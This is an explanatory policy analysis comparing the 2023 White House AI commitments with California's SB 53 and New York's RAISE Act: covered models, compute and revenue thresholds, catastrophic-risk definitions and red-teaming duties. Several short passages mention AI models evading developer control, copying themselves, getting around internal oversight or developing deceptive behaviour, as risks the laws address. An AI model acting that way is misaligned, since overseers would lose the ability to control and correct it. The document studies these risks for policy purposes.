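# The 2023 White House AI Commitments in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

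## The 2023 pledges and the path to two state laws

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House about how they would test, protect and describe their most powerful models. Two US states have since passed laws covering much of the same ground. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, the very large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and both deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

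A statute tightens a pledge if it requires more than the pledge did or makes the same promise enforceable, and loosens it if it requires less. It can also reinterpret the pledge by keeping its subject but changing the kind of duty, for instance from running tests to publishing a description of how a company runs them.

### What the companies promised

The seven original signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

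The text of the pledges is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a document of a few pages. In short form, with italics for the four pledges whose subjects return in both state laws, the companies promised the following:

1. *They will have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for misuse, societal risks and dangers to national security.*
2. *They will work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.*
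3. *They will invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders.*
4. They will reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses in their systems.
5. They will develop watermarks or similar tools that let people tell whether a picture, video or recording came from an AI system.
6. *They will publish reports on what their new models can do, where the models fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.*
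7. They will give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. They will build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Neither state law gives developers a duty that matches pledges 4, 5, 7 or 8. California comes closest to pledge 8 with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but the state and its universities are responsible for it, not developers.

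Red-teaming takes its name from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Testers deliberately attack a model. They might disguise a request for weapon instructions as fiction, or give the model hacking tools and a practice network to see how far it gets. Unlike a benchmark, which measures how well a model answers a fixed set of questions, red-teaming looks for the worst thing the model will do under pressure. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill and time, so failing to find a problem does not show that none exists. The White House text itself describes this kind of evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

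Model weights are the numbers, billions of them or more, that training adjusts until a model turns inputs into useful outputs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars finding the right values, which are then stored in files. Anyone who copies the files and has the hardware can run the model and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Pledge 3 therefore commits the companies to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property.

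The White House acknowledged that the pledges had little legal force. It called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies intend the pledges to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so it is open to argument whether a state law can end a pledge.

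### From Washington to Sacramento and Albany

The first binding obligations came in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilization, to require reports from companies training models above a set amount of computing power. These companies had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order covered the subjects of pledges 1 and 3 for about fifteen months, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

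One clear trace of Biden's order in the state laws is its reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, records that the bill used the same threshold as the order. SB 53 and the RAISE Act now use it too, though it does not appear in the 2023 pledges.

The seven original White House signers made a second set of promises on 21 May 2024, when they and nine other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The central promise, which was not among the eight White House pledges, was that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds in advance, meaning levels of risk that the company would regard as intolerable without adequate safeguards,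 and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. A few developers had written such frameworks before the Seoul commitments made them a general expectation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

California's first bill, SB 1047, would have required much more than documents. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in early 2024. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered that April required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify their answer under penalty of perjury. Developers who could not rule them out had to install safeguards, including the means to shut the model down completely. Legislators later amended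 the bill, but it stayed demanding. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, SB 1047 would have set up a state board for frontier models, required outside audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offences.

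Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces at length, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objections were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He then asked for that analysis from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

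The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill. Under the motto "trust, but verify", it argued that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, so policy should begin with disclosure. As one comparison, it cited the tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It recommended public information on how companies assess and reduce risk, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. It also called for evaluation by independent third parties, reasoning that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of such a new technology.

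Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. Three weeks after the report came out, he rewrote the bill based on the report. His 9 July announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes a requirement for the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report their most serious incidents. States were still free to pass such a law because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision blocking state AI regulation from a federal budget bill.

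The bill expanded over a week in July and was later narrowed. At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to amendments set out in full in *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The largest would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, in line with the report's case for outside evaluation. The audit requirement had been removed by September. The committee lists the other changes in the final amendments, which it attributes to concerns raised by opponents: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, the annual revenue that triggers the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use only in-house. They would instead give the state confidential summaries of those assessments.

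Business groups still objected that the bill regulated developers by their size instead of the danger of their models, and the governor's own experts had warned against thresholds of that kind. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, but he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing the earlier bill. The two bills differed less in which companies they covered than in how much they required of them. SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market, while SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework of their own design and follow it.

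New York's path to a similar law was shorter. Its legislature passed the original RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, on 12 June 2025, before either of the Assembly committee's hearings on California's SB 53. The bill required safety protocols and disclosure of serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division would have enforced it, starting 90 days after the governor's signature.

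Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but the legislature soon replaced it. On 8 January 2026 Gounardes introduced the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It repeals the original article and substitutes a new one that takes most of its definitions and duties word for word from SB 53. It also moves the start date to 1 January 2027, lowers the top penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and gives the work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors' announcement of the new law, still claims protections beyond California's. For example, the law keeps the 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days.

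### Descent or resemblance

The sponsors of both laws have described them as making earlier promises binding. Wiener wrote in July 2025 that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and he repeated the sentence in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, a release issued after the bill passed. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes Bores telling CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".

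In Senator Scott Wiener's July release, the words "voluntary commitments" link to the Seoul text rather than to the White House pledges, which are better known in the United States. New York's sponsors seem to have meant the Seoul commitments too. In June 2025, Gounardes (2025) wrote in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that many major companies had "voluntarily committed to create safety plans" without any legal requirement to do so. This fits the Seoul commitments but not the eight pledges of 2023, none of which concerns a safety plan.

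The committee papers support the same conclusion, mostly by omission. Neither of the two SB 53 analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions the 2023 pledges or Seoul. The September analysis names the bill's inspirations as SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the California Report. When the Senate Judiciary Committee surveyed existing frameworks for responsible AI in April 2024, it covered the Asilomar Principles of 2017, the federal risk management framework, the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and two open letters about extreme risks. It left out the White House pledges, which were less than nine months old. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also omits the pledges and credits the California Report.

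Supporters of SB 53 did refer loosely to promises in their letters to the committee. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, wrote that the required protocols were in line with commitments companies had already made, but did not say which ones. Anthropic was more specific, but cited conduct instead of commitments. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" the company already followed, naming its Responsible Scaling Policy and the long technical reports it releases with each model. It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches.

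The best evidence is in the legislative findings, the opening passages where a legislature gives its reasons. According to a draft finding in the July analysis, AI developers "have already voluntarily committed to creating safety and security protocols" and to releasing the results of risk assessments. In the AGORA copy of the enacted version, the major developers have "already voluntarily established" a custom of writing, following and publishing safety frameworks, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The wording thus changed over the summer from describing a commitment to describing an existing practice. The final text criticizes that practice as uneven but doesn't accuse any developer of breaking a commitment.

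New York's findings repeat this passage almost exactly, with "information" in place of "reporting". They also repeat much else from California's findings. For example, the New York State Senate text lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits that AI may bring to New Yorkers, as California's does for Californians. The present RAISE Act is almost certainly derived from SB 53.

The White House pledges could still have influenced both laws indirectly, through the Seoul commitments. The introduction to those commitments has a paragraph on current best practice that restates all eight subjects of the 2023 pledges in nearly the same order, from red-teaming to addressing the world's greatest challenges. A company that had made the White House pledges therefore renewed them in passing when it signed at Seoul. Some of the pledges' wording may have reached the statutes this way. Pledge 3 concerns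 "unreleased model weights" and threats from insiders, and both statutes require a framework to cover protecting "unreleased model weights" from "internal or external parties". The similarity is suggestive, but such phrases were common in the field by 2025, so a drafter could have picked them up almost anywhere.

So the statutes resemble the pledges, but they descend from the safety frameworks that companies began to write in late 2023 and that became standard after the Seoul summit. Where a law requires less than a pledge did, there is little reason to think that legislators deliberately weakened the pledge, because nothing in these papers suggests that they consulted it. "Loosened" here describes only the result, not anyone's intention.

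The table outlines the duties in the two laws, which fall most heavily on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Regulator | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports; the attorney general enforces | An office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) administers the act; the attorney general sues for most penalties |
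| Safety framework | Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | The same, with a description "in detail" |
| New models | Publish a transparency report at or before release | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule |
| Models in internal use | Send Cal OES summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments, by default every three months | Send the same summaries to the DFS office |
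| Other main duties | Protect whistleblowers | File a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the DFS office's costs |

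## Which models, companies and harms are covered

Nearly every duty in the two laws depends on a definition. A developer must publish a transparency report only for a frontier model, needs a safety framework only if its revenue is high enough, and must assess only risks that count as catastrophic. The White House pledges were also limited to certain models, though these were vaguely defined. They applied to whichever companies signed and covered a much wider range of harms.

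### Models: from "more powerful" to 10^26 operations

Where a pledge in the White House text mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier, as of July 2023, are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The signers' red-teaming pledge therefore did not cover the models they were already selling, only later, more powerful ones.

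Which later models the promises cover depends on the word "current". If it means current in July 2023, the promises cover nearly every large model released since, because almost all of them outperform GPT-4. If it means current at the time of each release, they cover only models that outperform everything already on the market, and a company that never releases such a model never has to test one. The list of named models supports the first reading but doesn't settle the question. The text also doesn't explain how to judge which of two models is "overall" more powerful when one is better at code and the other at biology. Each company could decide for itself what both terms mean.

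Both statutes instead count the calculations used to train a model. In the AGORA copy of SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. This definition probably excludes a model that only generates images, however much computing went into it, whereas the White House pledges cover more powerful successors to DALL-E 2.

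The statutes count the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 operations for the original run and 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold of 10^26, but the total is 1.1×10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

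Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do, so it matters that the count of computing includes it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A count that stopped after the first stage would have missed the computing behind that gain.

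Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, but the definition doesn't say whether the computing used to train the larger model counts toward the smaller one's total. A startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition of "frontier developer" depends on how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use". Because intended computing counts, a developer qualifies when it starts a large enough training run, well before the model is finished.

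### The threshold in 2026

When California adopted the threshold, it seemed reasonable to expect that leading models would soon pass it and stay above it. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's note on his blog.

That expectation has held only in part. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get more capability from the same amount of computing.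 *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

Kaplan was therefore counting roughly what the statute counts. Under SB 53, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it, cover it in the safety framework, or send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using it in-house. If the model is involved in a critical safety incident, one of four kinds of serious event, the statute encourages but does not require the developer to report it.

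Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer, since "most" implies that some of its models passed the compute threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having done so. But many of the duties apply to individual models, so for most of the 2026 Claude models, anything Anthropic publishes about safety is still voluntary under SB 53.

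The pledges cover at least some of these models, because a model that advances the frontier is more powerful than the existing frontier. The law is looser than the pledges for such models, which legislators probably did not foresee. In their findings, as copied in AGORA, they describe a need to address "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also warn that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. They do not discuss large companies whose leading models use too little computing power for the law to cover them.

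An earlier version of the bill might have covered that case. The California State Assembly privacy committee's September analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which models the law covers. A transparency report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include the amount of computing used in training. If a company releases a model without a report, it may have broken the law, or the law may not apply to that model.

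This uncertainty may have contributed to a remark by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, which had examined SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August 2026 about the Hugging Face breach, she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She added that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. She could also have meant the computing threshold, and the December figures make that reading more plausible for Anthropic. Her remark suggests that seven months after SB 53 took effect, she could not tell which companies were complying, but it is not evidence that any company broke the law.

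A lower threshold would bring more models under the law. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations as its marker for the most capable general-purpose models, and a similar figure has come up in the American debate. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold this low could burden smaller developers and so favour the best-funded laboratories. He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, an estimate that is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's figures unless Sacks meant only the very largest models. His objection is also weaker against a law like SB 53, where the most demanding duties depend on revenue as well as computing.

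Measuring what models can do would be more direct than measuring the computing used to train them. Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development, as Radar Digital describes it, combines tests of a model's final capabilities, tests of its ability to escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new systems. If a statute relied on capabilities, however, a developer would not know before training whether the law applied. It can estimate its computing in advance, but it learns what the model can do only during or after training.

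California's Department of Technology must consider this trade-off when it advises the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. SB 53 directs it to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they train or deploy a model, and that outsiders can verify. The first two criteria favour a compute count, but the third counts against one, at least while developers can keep the number private. The department must also take account of thresholds used elsewhere, and follow a federal definition where that would serve the law's purposes.

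The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee. Legislators later removed that power, so changing the definition now requires another statute. In New York, the DFS office may propose updates to the law in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028.

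California may also move away from thresholds for some purposes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state itself set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The current definitions apply until the legislature acts on these proposals.

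### Companies: from signers to a revenue test

The pledges applied only to companies that signed them, and all sixteen signers made the same promises regardless of size. A developer could decline to sign, as Elon Musk's xAI did.

The laws apply whether or not a developer agrees to them. Every frontier developer, however small, must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers face penalties, and only they must also publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments in the transparency report and tell the state about risks from internal use of their models.

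The $500 million test for a large developer counts gross revenue from the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Revenue from any business counts, including Amazon's retail sales. A startup therefore counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue, but the revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control is not included.

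Many of the companies that made the pledges may have no obligations under either law. Adobe, IBM and Salesforce each earn far more than $500 million a year, but none is a frontier developer unless it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Building products on another company's model does not make a company a frontier developer. The laws are narrower than the pledges in this respect, but they also cover developers that never signed.

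The revenue test is easy to apply, since a company's accounts settle most cases, but it responds slowly. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would keep its lighter duties until 1 January 2028, however powerful the models it released in the meantime. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could stay in the lighter group for years. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers, but sales are an imperfect measure of resources. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the question of which companies to cover among the choices that will shape California's approach for years.

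New York adds a territorial limit. According to the New York State Senate text, the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A San Francisco developer that offers its model to customers in New York has deployed it there in part, so the act covers the model, and few large developers would give up that market to avoid the law. The clearest case outside the act is a model that a company trains and uses only in another state. If staff in a New York office used it, the model would arguably be operating in the state, and the act would apply.

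The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York research institutions share computing power. Without these exemptions, a big university that trained a frontier model could have counted as a large frontier developer, because tuition, grants and hospital income can exceed $500 million a year. Few universities can afford 10^26 operations, so the university exemption probably matters little for now. It does not cover universities in other states or companies that professors set up to sell their work. Government laboratories also appear to fall outside the act, since its definition of a "person" lists private bodies and "nongovernmental" organizations.

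One New York provision partly addresses the problem that Bauer-Kahan raised. The DFS office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, though the list will not show which of their models are above the threshold.

### Harms: what counts as a catastrophe

Both laws define catastrophic risk in the same words. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must also be a risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

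- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes three kinds of harm. The first is harm from information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. The second is harm from lawful activity by the federal government, such as a lawful military operation. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. New York also specifies that a loss in the value of equity does not count as property loss, so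 a breach whose only harm was a $2 billion fall in a company's market value would not meet the test.

All the conditions must hold at once, which excludes some very serious harms. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice and 200 people die over a year, each in a separate case. These deaths don't qualify because no single incident killed more than 50 people, and bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. Or suppose a criminal gang directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid and 60 people die. The death toll is high enough, but humans supervised the attack, so it does not fit the second kind of conduct. The law does not treat the danger as catastrophic unless the model also evaded someone's control.

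Pledge 1 set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The table compares the risks the companies promised to examine in red-teaming with those the statutes cover.

| Risk | Pledge 1 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biological, chemical and radiological | The same, plus nuclear, if the model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Any help in finding or exploiting weaknesses | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
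| Use of tools and control of physical systems | Included | Only through one of the listed kinds of conduct |
| Models that copy themselves | Included | Probably a form of evading control |
| Bias, discrimination and other societal risks | Included | Not included |

The statutes name nuclear weapons, which pledge 1 does not, and are more explicit than the pledge about models that escape control. They cover cyberattacks more narrowly and omit societal risks. The companies also promised to address societal risks in their public reports (pledge 6) and research (pledge 7), but neither statute requires this.

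There is a good case for keeping the definition narrow. The AGORA copy includes a finding that favours "targeted interventions", and a court can measure deaths and dollar losses. People disagree about what makes a model fair, and reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, so a statutory duty to assess bias would require the legislature to choose a measure or leave the choice to developers.

Other laws can also deal with these harms closer to where they happen. The Governor of California lists separate state laws on children and companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers, among other subjects. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the No Robo Bosses Act, a bill passed by the legislature in 2026 that would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The bill would put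 the duty on the employer, who makes the decision and knows the worker. The RAISE Act leaves existing legal duties in place, so a developer cannot use the Act's narrow scope as a defence against a claim under discrimination law.

But laws about particular uses do not fully replace testing by the developer. If thousands of employers use the same model to sort job applications, each sees only its own results, while the developer can test the model across many kinds of applicants before anyone uses it. Pledge 1 asked developers to do this kind of testing, which a rule against fully automated dismissals would not require.

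The gap on cyberattacks is harder to defend. Criminal law can punish the people who direct an attack, but it does not make the developer study beforehand how much its model would help an attacker. The signers promised in 2023 to study this, while the statutes require it only where the model would act without meaningful human oversight. But for weapons of mass destruction, the statutes cover a model that helps a human attacker. Neither law's findings explain why cyberattacks should be different.

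High minimums for harm also limit what the state learns from smaller events. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable, because an agency flooded with minor reports might miss the serious ones. But an event that harms nobody can still expose a weakness that would matter in a more capable model. The yearly review may not address this, because the Department of Technology must reconsider only three definitions, and catastrophic risk is not one of them.

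## Red-teaming: from a promise to test to a duty to describe testing

The pledges and the two laws set different expectations for developers, even where they cover the same model and the same danger. Companies that made pledge 1 promised to attack their own models and to have outsiders attack them too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead require a large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it deals with catastrophic risk. The developer largely decides how much red-teaming the framework involves.

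### What the signers promised to test

The signers of the White House text committed to develop a detailed regime of "internal and external red-teaming" for "all major public releases of new models within scope", drawing on independent experts in the relevant fields. They also promised to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the use of tools and physical systems; self-copying; and societal risks.

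The cyber item includes a caveat that the same skills can also help defenders, so a company may reasonably leave them in a model even after its testers find them.

The pledge is fairly firm on outside testing. A signer that released a major new model in scope without any external red-teaming broke the pledge, however good its internal tests were. But the pledge sets no minimum for the number of testers, the time they get or their access to the model. Two professors with a week's access to the finished chatbot might have satisfied it. The pledge also doesn't define "major".

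Pledge 1 has two larger gaps. It does not commit a company to act on what the testers find, such as by fixing the model or delaying its release. It also applies only to public releases, so a company could use a new model internally for months without testing it. Pledge 1 itself gives no deadline for the tests, but the introduction to the pledges implies that they should come before release, because it describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public".

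The signers also promised to advance research on red-teaming, on making models harder to misuse, and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. They agreed to describe their testing procedures in their public reports.

### What a framework has to cover

Both laws list ten subjects that a frontier AI framework must address, and the word "test" appears in none of them. Five of the ten cover roughly the ground of pledge 1. According to the AGORA copy of SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer approaches:

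- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations, meaning safeguards, based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards;
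- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Developers were already using thresholds of this kind when the legislature took up SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes two examples in its July 2025 analysis. One of Google's thresholds is reached when a model helps significantly with high-impact cyberattacks, enough to cut the attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level below that threshold. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk.

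Each company had chosen both its threshold and the tests that showed how close a model was to it. SB 53 leaves those choices with the developer, since it refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". Two companies with equally capable models can set very different thresholds and both comply.

The item on mitigations fills a gap in pledge 1, at least on paper, by connecting test results to safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who can use the model, or further training. But the law does not require the safeguards to be adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's paper, points out that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. That is true unless the company has promised a safeguard in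 its own framework. If it has promised a certain filter for models above a certain threshold, for example, it must install that filter.

The two items on internal use go well beyond the pledge. The Assembly committee's reason for covering such use was that the most serious risks may emerge long before the public sees a model. It quoted the California Report's warning that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behavior and evade oversight. SB 53 does not define "extensively", though. A few researchers trying out a new model overnight probably wouldn't count as extensive use, while having a model write code for the whole company almost certainly would. Developers will have to set a threshold between these cases, preferably in the framework.

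The laws require less than the pledge does on outside testing. Pledge 1 refers to "independent domain experts", while the statutes refer only to "third parties", which they don't define. The difference could matter because the California Report distinguishes evaluators under contract to the developer, which it calls second parties, from third parties without commercial ties. An earlier draft of SB 53 used "third party" for an evaluator that "contracts with a large developer", so a paid contractor probably counts under the final text. A developer that uses no outside evaluators could arguably comply by stating that it uses none.

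Neither law orders a developer to run any particular test or hire an outside tester, but a developer must "comply with" its framework. The July 2025 draft required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol, and legislators had added the words "comply with" by September. If a company writes that outside biologists will test every new frontier model before release, then skips that testing for one model because a competitor is about to launch, it has broken the law and risks a penalty.

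According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the July hearing that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols", which they must then publish and follow.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

The two laws list the ten subjects in almost identical words but introduce them differently. SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" them, while the RAISE Act, in the text of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them.

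An approach can be general. A company might write, "We consult outside experts where appropriate, taking into account the novelty of the model and the availability of qualified evaluators." This describes an approach without committing the company to any outside testing. A description of how the company *handles* outside testing should cover what actually happens, including who decides whether to bring in experts, at what stage, and what the experts get to see. A regulator could argue that New York requires companies to describe their practice, while California accepts a description of their policy.

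That argument would be weak if it rested on the verb alone, because "handles" has no settled legal meaning and a court could easily treat the two words as synonyms. The phrase "in detail" is more useful to a regulator because it gives grounds for rejecting a framework that discusses all ten subjects only in general terms. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", and a framework without detail is arguably not compliant.

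New York's DFS office can also spell out what the phrase means, because it may adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could, for example, require a framework to name the kinds of tests a developer runs, state its thresholds precisely and specify how much access outside evaluators get. It probably could not order the tests themselves, since the additional requirements the act mentions all concern information.

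No California agency has a comparable power over frameworks. Cal OES can make rules recognizing equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, but it has no general authority to define what a framework must contain. If the attorney general thought a framework too vague, a court would have to decide how much description "approaches" requires. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Singer and colleagues, still lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

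New York's wording may also affect what Californians read, because a developer that sells in both states has little reason to write two frameworks, and one detailed enough for New York would satisfy California too.

### How the audits dropped out

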